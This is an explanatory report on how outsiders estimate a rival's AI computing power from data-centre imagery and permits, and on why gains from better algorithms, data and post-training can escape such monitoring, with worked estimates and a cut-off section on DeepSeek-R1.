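# AI capability gains that leave no visible compute signature

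## What outsiders can see of a rival's computing power

An AI developer can make its models more capable by adding computing power or by getting more out of what it has. Adding computing power on a large scale leaves traces that outsiders can observe, such as buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and chip orders. These traces form a compute signature ("compute" is the field's word for the computing power used to train or run AI models). Better algorithms, better training data or longer running time on the same machines may leave no such traces.

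Proposals to deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it, and proposals to cap AI training by treaty, both assume that one state can tell roughly how far another has come. Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to watch. States that judge a rival's progress by its data centres could miss some of it, depending on what happens inside them and how much of that is visible from outside.

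### How a model is made, and what FLOP measure

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next fragment of text across trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training is all the training that follows. Some of it teaches the model to imitate good answers, and a growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running the trained model. The same chips can do all of this work, and the stages overlap, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which is itself inference.

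The computing used to train AI models is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips. The largest training runs use far more. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the computing behind AI, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

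A FLOP count is a total, whereas a chip has a speed. To get from one to the other takes four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

An outsider can estimate the first two factors from a site's size and equipment, but the share of the peak that a developer achieves and how long it runs a job depend on software and management.

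### Colossus 2 from the outside

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk's SpaceX formed after acquiring xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated log of the site, estimates its IT power at 946 megawatts (MW). IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware, excluding cooling. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. By November a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, at New Carlisle, had overtaken Colossus 2 with about 1,037 MW.

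Outsiders could follow the construction of Colossus 2 almost step by step. Land clearing began next to an existing building at the end of February 2025. By 8 September, satellite images showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi that were not yet fully connected. Six weeks later the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to that point. New arrays of cooling fans appeared over the winter. IT power reached an estimated 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June, less than sixteen months after land clearing began. A third building, whose roof was half finished in June, should bring the site to about 1,500 MW in early 2027.

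These figures rely heavily on the owner's disclosures. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1, which gave chip counts and megawatts for each phase. The first cluster, for example, had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. Epoch AI multiplies server power by a standard factor of 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives the 239 MW in its log. By the same factor, the 946 MW figure corresponds to about 830 MW of server power. Equipment at the site pointed to a similar total, with enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. A government running a secret project would file no prospectus, so a foreign analyst would have only the cooling equipment and turbines to work from. At Colossus 2,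 those would have given an estimate within about 10% of the published one.

Colossus 2 is also large enough to finish a large training run quickly. Its chips have a combined theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second in the 8-bit number format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. If a single run used the whole site and achieved a third of that peak, it would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under four hours and match the compute used for Grok 4's entire training in about eight days. The site took more than a year to build, in plain view, but a run that crosses the European threshold could start and finish there between two satellite passes.

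### How analysts turn images into megawatts

AI data centres are hard to hide because of the heat they produce. Nearly all the electricity that chips draw ends up as heat, and AI developers pack their chips tightly so they can exchange data quickly. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 processors in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Moving air cannot carry that much heat away from so small a space, as Epoch AI explains, so liquid runs over the chips and takes the heat to machinery outdoors. Some sites use chillers, which work like refrigerators, and others use towers that evaporate water.

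Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds and measures AI data centres, starting from news reports, company announcements and databases. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there from an Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and a nearby electrical substation. Permits provide information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American sites normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, the buildings planned and the owner's name.

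The central calculation converts cooling into computing hardware:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. An overhead term corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW with its model. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which is equivalent to about 212 MW under standard conversions.

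For most sites, there is no other figure against which to check Epoch AI's estimates of power capacity from cooling equipment. By the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's output was between 77% and 118% of it, though the model had been tuned partly on those same cases. Epoch AI now expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building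 too small to use that much.

To estimate computing power from megawatts, Epoch AI also needs to know which chips a data centre uses. If the owner has not disclosed this, Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the company was acquiring about three months earlier. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server's power. A different guess about the chip type therefore changes the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 the group cut its figure for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from the equivalent of 89,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 81,000, and revised which Huawei chips it thought were inside.

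Horinger is a better guide than Memphis to what one state could learn about another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the campus from its ground-breaking in October 2023 and tries to determine when the machines in each building came on. The analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and the coloured smears that spinning fan blades leave in satellite images. In March 2026 one building had vapour over it, while another had cooling towers but no vapour and a crane still overhead, so they counted only the first as running. By August they estimated the campus's power at 170 MW, and its computing capacity was about 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The log lists Huawei as the owner of the chips but lists no user.

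*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that imagery works best during construction. Site clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing and the installation of cooling happen in a known order, and most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Watchers therefore tend to get a year or more of warning, though xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in 122 days. They can also catch a developer exaggerating its progress. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete, but images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Much less is visible once a site is running. Activity may show up only as vehicles, which prove little more than that staff have come to work, according to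 the report. Satellites that photograph heat may help, since heat would be some guide to how hard a site is working. One launched in March 2026 can pick out details 3.5 metres across.

Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Even so, a state that builds a gigawatt of new capacity in one place should assume others will notice.

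### What stays out of sight

The purpose of the chips is much harder to establish. In a passage of the same prospectus reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while also selling capacity there to Anthropic, a competitor. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was taking over the older Colossus 1 and xAI was continuing on Colossus 2. By August, Epoch AI was listing three users at the newer site, the third being Cursor, which makes programming tools. The chillers look the same whichever company is using the chips, and whether it is training a model or answering millions of customers' questions.

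A site's user can change faster than anyone can build a new site. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would have all of Colossus 1, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the price for capacity across both sites came to $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. A leading AI developer thus gained a supercomputer without building one. The public knows of the deal because Anthropic chose to announce it and securities law required SpaceX to disclose the terms. Two parties under no such obligation could have made the same deal without disclosing it.

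The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cited a Bloomberg story based on people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Even perfect images of the site would not let an analyst confirm that purpose or detect a later switch to training.

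A site's capacity also doesn't show how much computing it does. Epoch AI's megawatt figures give the power a site can draw, and it may at times draw less. Power draw is itself a poor guide to how much useful arithmetic the chips finish. ActuIA, a trade publication, reported that xAI's utilization of its own chips was 11% shortly before the Anthropic deal. The sourcing is thin for such a striking number, but if the true figure was close to that, xAI could have tripled its computing by fixing its software, and the site would have looked no different.

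According to Ansari, a site's power consumption alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. Software that classifies workloads has done much better, identifying AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But it needs data on network traffic, memory use and the activity of individual chips, which only the data centre's operator has. A cooperative cloud company could supply this data to its own government, whereas a rival state would need a spy or an inspection agreement to get it.

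Algorithms are even harder to observe, because a more efficient training method runs on the same chips and sends the same heat to the same cooling towers. Even after a model is public, it can be hard to tell where it came from. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. An observer may therefore know about a data centre and a model but be unable to tell whether one produced the other.

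Outsiders can miss some of a rival's computing power when a developer buys smuggled chips, rents capacity abroad through intermediaries, or spreads its work over many small sites and several cloud providers, none of which sees the whole. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like the identity checks banks make on their customers to know how China uses the computing power it can access. More inspectors, tighter customs controls and fuller customer records would ease these problems, because they are problems of counting hardware. But even a complete and accurate count of the world's chips would not show that a developer was getting more from chips everyone already knew about.

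### Effective compute

To compare gains of that kind with gains from new hardware, researchers express both in the same unit. The reasoning, which Epoch AI sets out in a newsletter essay on software progress, starts from a curve. Take one way of training a model, spend more and more compute on it, and plot how capable the result is. A better method or better data shifts the curve so that each level of capability needs less compute than before. The size of the shift is an efficiency factor, and from it follows the definition:

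effective compute = physical training compute in FLOP × efficiency factor since a chosen base date

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a base date, when the efficiency factor is 1 by definition. A year later it trains another with the same compute, on the same chips and for the same number of weeks. By then its researchers have found methods and data that reach any given level of capability with a quarter of the compute. The efficiency factor is now 4, so the new model's effective compute is 8 × 10^26 FLOP. With the old methods, the laboratory would have needed four times as many chips to get the same result in the same time. For a site the size of Colossus 2, that would mean about 3,800 MW, well above the 2,263 MW planned for the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, which is due in 2028.

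The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit. In the example, it is 4. The term usually applies to a single change, such as a new training method, while the efficiency factor combines all such changes since the base date. Two independent improvements with gains of 2 each would also bring the efficiency factor to 4.

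OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two models performed similarly, though GPT-5 took around a fifth of the training compute. Anyone who ranked the two companies by the size of their training runs would have put xAI far ahead. The comparison is weak evidence that OpenAI's methods were five times as efficient, because two data points are a poor basis for a curve. The essay mentions the pair in a note, and its author doubts that the gap reflects genuine software progress.

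The definition assumes that the efficiency factor is the same for small and large runs, which may be false, and estimates of how fast the factor grows differ enormously. The definition also fails for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can produce a capable model with very little compute, but only because someone has already trained the stronger model. It reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but in the standard picture it does not let the same compute budget reach a higher level, as a true increase in effective compute would.

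### Three meanings of "invisible"

A gain in capability can be invisible in three senses, which discussions often fail to distinguish. A gain that is invisible in any of these senses may still have used computing power.

The simplest reason a capability gain might leave no visible sign is that the developer needed no new chips. Satellite images, permits and customs records would then show nothing new. The gain may still have used a lot of compute. For example, if SpaceXAI moved half of Colossus 2 from serving customers to a record-breaking training run, it would not have to buy any processors.

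A separate claim is that the developer spent no more total FLOP on the new model, including post-training, than it had spent before. This claim matters to a regulator who relies on FLOP thresholds, but images cannot test it. A company may build a huge data centre for inference while its training runs stay the same size, or triple its training runs on hardware it has owned for years. Regulators have so far had to take the developer's word for the total. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported training compute.

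In the most demanding sense, a gain leaves no visible signature only if someone with access to the machines' own records would have noticed no change in the pattern of work. A gain can meet both of the other conditions and fail this one. Reinforcement learning, for example, alternates between generating attempts and updating the weights. A cloud operator who watched network traffic and chip activity might be able to tell it from pre-training or from serving customers, though satellite images would not show the difference. It is uncertain how much inside access would help against a developer with something to hide, because nobody has systematically tested workload classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

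## From LSTM to Transformer: measuring gains from better algorithms and data

Until about 2017 most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, which compares each word directly with the words before it. Developers who switched to the Transformer got better models from the same chips, and almost every leading language model since then has used that design.

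The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute a developer uses, so no single number describes it. This affects most published estimates of how fast developers are learning to do more with the same hardware.

### Fitting lines and fitting equations

Researchers measure growth in the efficiency factor in two main ways. In the simpler one, they choose a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and list the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. They then plot compute against release date and draw a line through the points. If one model reaches the score with 10^25 FLOP and another does so 18 months later with 10^24, the compute needed has fallen tenfold, or by a factor of 4.6 per year.

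Few models qualify for any one line, so the slope can vary greatly with the choice of score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed this for image recognition. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold fall per year. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88%, close to the best results of the time, every 0.67 months, which would cut compute about 250,000-fold in a year. Language models can give equally absurd rates. Epoch AI annualised the fivefold difference in training compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which were released a month apart, and got 5^12, or about 240 million times a year.

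The other way is to write down an equation that links compute, date and performance, and to fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes their equation as:

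loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. The terms q_N and q_D represent how well a developer uses each weight and each piece of text, and Ho and colleagues let both grow exponentially with the calendar date. The fitted growth implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

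Whitfill objects that this equation treats all developers' methods as equally good on any given date. But some laboratories are ahead of others, and each decides how large a training run to attempt after seeing how well its methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also gather the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data and understates progress. If better methods let a laboratory succeed with less data, the fit overstates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year and a moderate correlation between methods and data. The fit returned 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, though the size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

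Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. The exponent β describes how quickly loss falls as training data grows. Their fit gave a value of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed gave about 0.37. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, the fit may overstate it about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a halving time of 8 months would become six years. Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass because the studies differ in many other respects. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset, but Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a piece for Epoch AI.

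### Estimates up to late 2026

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training. Several later estimates use benchmark scores, which post-training also raises, and most of these are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates progress by both methods. Scher (2025) fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

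| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Mainly a fitted equation | About 3 times a year; 1.5 to 64 when recalculated on newer data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | Equation and lines | 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method; full range 2 to 400 |
| Scher, as listed by Epoch AI | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | Lines | Median 16 times a year; overall guess 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 |
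| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the literature | 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2-level loss, 2019–2026 | Change in training time | 700-fold in total, or about 2.5 times a year |

Scher's median is more trustworthy than the weighted average of the same lines. That average is nearly 60 times a year, but one line that implies a 30,000-fold fall in a year pulls it up. The 700-fold figure may not measure only FLOP saved, because it is based on training time, which also falls when engineers keep the chips busier.

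Ho's tenfold figure is the best single summary available, but it is tentative, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next. Comparing a single pair of OpenAI models gives a lower estimate of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The leading developers could narrow the range by publishing their own measurements. Cunningham and colleagues rank the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the field.

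### Catch-up gains and frontier gains

A trend line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute measures catch-up gains. It shows how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. These gains let a developer with modest hardware reach last year's level. Frontier gains produce a model that can do more than any before it, and let a leading developer pass this year's level without adding hardware.

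Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader got there, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. But extra compute alone may bring diminishing improvements at the frontier, which would make better methods more valuable there. Nobody has measured both rates well enough to say how far apart they are.

Grok 4's training used about fifty times as much compute as the European threshold. If the compute needed for the same capability falls tenfold a year, another developer could match Grok 4 with a run below the threshold after about 1.7 years. This would take one year at the fast end of Ho's interval and more than five and a half years at the slow end.

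Frontier gains are harder to measure because nobody has trained a model using the old methods and today's compute, which is the comparison needed to show how much today's methods add at today's scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest with historical data. It estimates how much capability rose each year for a given amount of training compute, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale. There were also too few models trained with different amounts of compute to test whether the gain depends on how much the developer uses. Testing that requires an experiment that trains the old designs again.

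### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure they attribute to Ho and colleagues, and looked for the innovations that had produced the gain. The final experiments used very little hardware by the standards of the field, taking three days on eight Nvidia V100 processors, a chip from 2017. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights.

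Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which a researcher removes one improvement from a modern model, or replaces it with an older version, and trains the model again. The extra compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. They tested changes such as how the network encodes the position of each word, how it keeps its internal signals in a workable range, and how the size of its adjustments shrinks during training. A few of the changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of close to 2 or more, but most reduced it by a factor of less than 1.5.

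The small gains did not multiply either. Forethought, a research group that studies AI's future progress, reports in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that one bundle of changes to the early Transformer saved a factor of 1.3 in compute, rather than the 3.5 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

At about 10^15 FLOP, all the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the replacement of the LSTM, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times in the current version of the paper. They multiplied this by factors from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into fragments. The total is about 76, and no collection of small improvements in the literature accounts for the further factor of 290 needed to reach 22,000.

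### From 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP

Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with increasing amounts of compute and compared how fast each improved. According to Epoch AI, in the first version of their paper a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so the advantage grew about fourfold with 30 times the compute.

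The advantage grows because the two designs follow power laws with different exponents. The part of the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM in the current version. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.5.

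The two points from the first version give nearly the same exponent, and anyone can extend them to the scale of a large training run:

exponent = ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

advantage at 10^23 FLOP ≈ 6.3 × (10^23 ÷ 10^15)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

Extending the first version's curve gives over 20,000, which is the same order of magnitude. It is also close to the 22,000 that the study was meant to explain, although that total is for 2023 and a smaller training budget.

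An extrapolation this long is very uncertain. The larger of the two points is at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and 10^23 is more than three million times that. The advantage at 10^23 would be about 6,000 if the true exponent were 0.37 and about 36,000 if it were 0.47. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale, so nobody knows whether the line stays straight. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

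The published totals have also changed. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 gives a gain of 6,930 times for 2023. The current version gives 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that the advantage grows with compute looks solid across the range they measured, but the figure for large models could be off by perhaps a factor of ten in either direction.

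In the current version, the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in the 3,360-fold gain. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's contribution at a factor of about 7, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Both figures can be right under their own assumptions, because the statistical model treated the Transformer's advantage as fixed, while the experiment allowed it to grow.

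Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction to how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan scaling, a rule OpenAI researchers published in 2020, put most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at similar rates. In the version Gundlach and colleagues use, the model would be about 2.8 times as large, with about 3.5 times as much text. The two rules give almost the same result at 10^20 FLOP, but by Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Chinchilla rule needs about 7 times less compute at 10^23 FLOP.

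According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, these two changes made up 91% of the gains in the study's first version when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The percentage is of the logarithm of the gain, since the gains multiply. Mixture-of-experts designs may belong with these changes. Gundlach and colleagues count the designs as a fixed factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rose with compute. One found a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

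### Progress without new inventions

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers choose as a baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then spends years only training larger copies of it. The efficiency of its models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. The first figure rises even though the design is unchanged, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

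Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured it. Byrnes thinks the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction mattered a great deal, but that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have probably improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30% a year. Better data, longer inputs and new kinds of post-training added further gains, though Byrnes doubts that a single efficiency number can capture the gains from post-training.

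This reading conflicts with a 2025 guess by at least one developer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that better methods were worth about a factor of 4 a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for Transformers alone. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees their utilization drop from 60% to 40% and then rewrites its software to get back to 60%, its engineers may record a 1.5-fold gain, while an outsider would see only more chips at the same utilization. Amodei knows far more about training large models than Byrnes, who admits having no experience of it, but Amodei has not published a breakdown that would settle the matter.

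Byrnes also tested the argument on nanochat, an open-source program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The training costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction by a factor of about 600. Byrnes guesses that this is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. The breakdown could easily be wrong, but the total is a useful check. Excluding hardware leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 a year, well below most of the estimates based on benchmarks.

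### How much comes from data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is progress in data. As Epoch AI summarises the case, developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

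GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. Better data, particularly through distillation, could explain much of the gain that design does not. But several studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced that this explanation accounts for the full difference.

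In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the gains from better training data with those from better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

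The data had changed a lot. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, holds about 9 billion text fragments from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 collection, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the text that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model.

When Patel and Han changed data and recipe together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over the six years. That is much less than the 44 times that comes from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects on the test score explains 88% of its variation. But effects that add up in test points do not necessarily multiply in compute, so the combined figure of 15 is safer to use.

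This is the strongest published evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from very small models. One of the collections, the Pile, includes scientific papers, computer code and court opinions. It did much worse than OpenWebText on tests made up mainly of questions in everyday English, but a programming test might have reversed the order. The experiment also left out text written by other models and text bought from human experts, which is where much of the money now goes.

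There are good reasons to expect the data advantage to shrink as models grow. A small model has limited capacity, so its developer must choose training text carefully, while a large model can train on mediocre text and still benefit from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer must repeat it many times, and in practice heavy repetition works worse than a larger collection of lower average quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot show.

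### What would show from outside

Outsiders have almost no chance of observing the discovery of a better design. Eight old processors running for three days were enough to measure the Transformer's growing advantage, and any university department could have run them unnoticed. Some discoveries need more compute. Researchers had to compare many large training runs to find the Chinchilla correction, because the error it fixed hardly mattered in small ones.

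Scale-dependent improvements need a lot of compute to deliver their full gains. Forethought's analysis uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, in which efficiency rises 21,400-fold by 2025 if compute grows as it did historically. If every developer had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from replacing the LSTM, which can happen only once. A state that sees no growth in a rival's hardware could therefore discount much of the historical rate of progress, and should not expect efficiency to keep rising tenfold, or even threefold, each year.

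That reassurance is incomplete, because a scale-dependent gain requires a lot of compute but not always an increase in compute. If a developer in 2023 had still been using LSTMs for training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to an early Transformer would have immediately raised its efficiency by a factor of about 352 on the chips it already owned. If someone now finds a design that improves on the Transformer the way the Transformer improved on the LSTM, every developer with a large cluster could use it at once. Forethought makes the related point that such an invention may be worth more the later it arrives.

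Better data can raise capability at any scale of hardware, and this may already have happened. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. A developer that buys data leaves a financial trail, as Surge AI's revenue suggests, and its contractors may talk about the work. A developer that uses its own staff or models to write the data leaves neither kind of evidence, although the models use some compute. None of these experiments covers post-training, and Patel and Han think that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

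## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained into an existing model

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On several tests of mathematics and programming it matched OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this kind of "reasoning model" four months earlier. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a model it had already built. The extra training took less than two weeks on 512 chips. DeepSeek published the method, the scores and eventually the chip-hours, which makes R1 one of the best-documented cases of a large gain from post-training.

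### How the training worked

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts Transformer that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of the H800 chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The resulting model predicted text well but solved only 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for talented secondary-school students.

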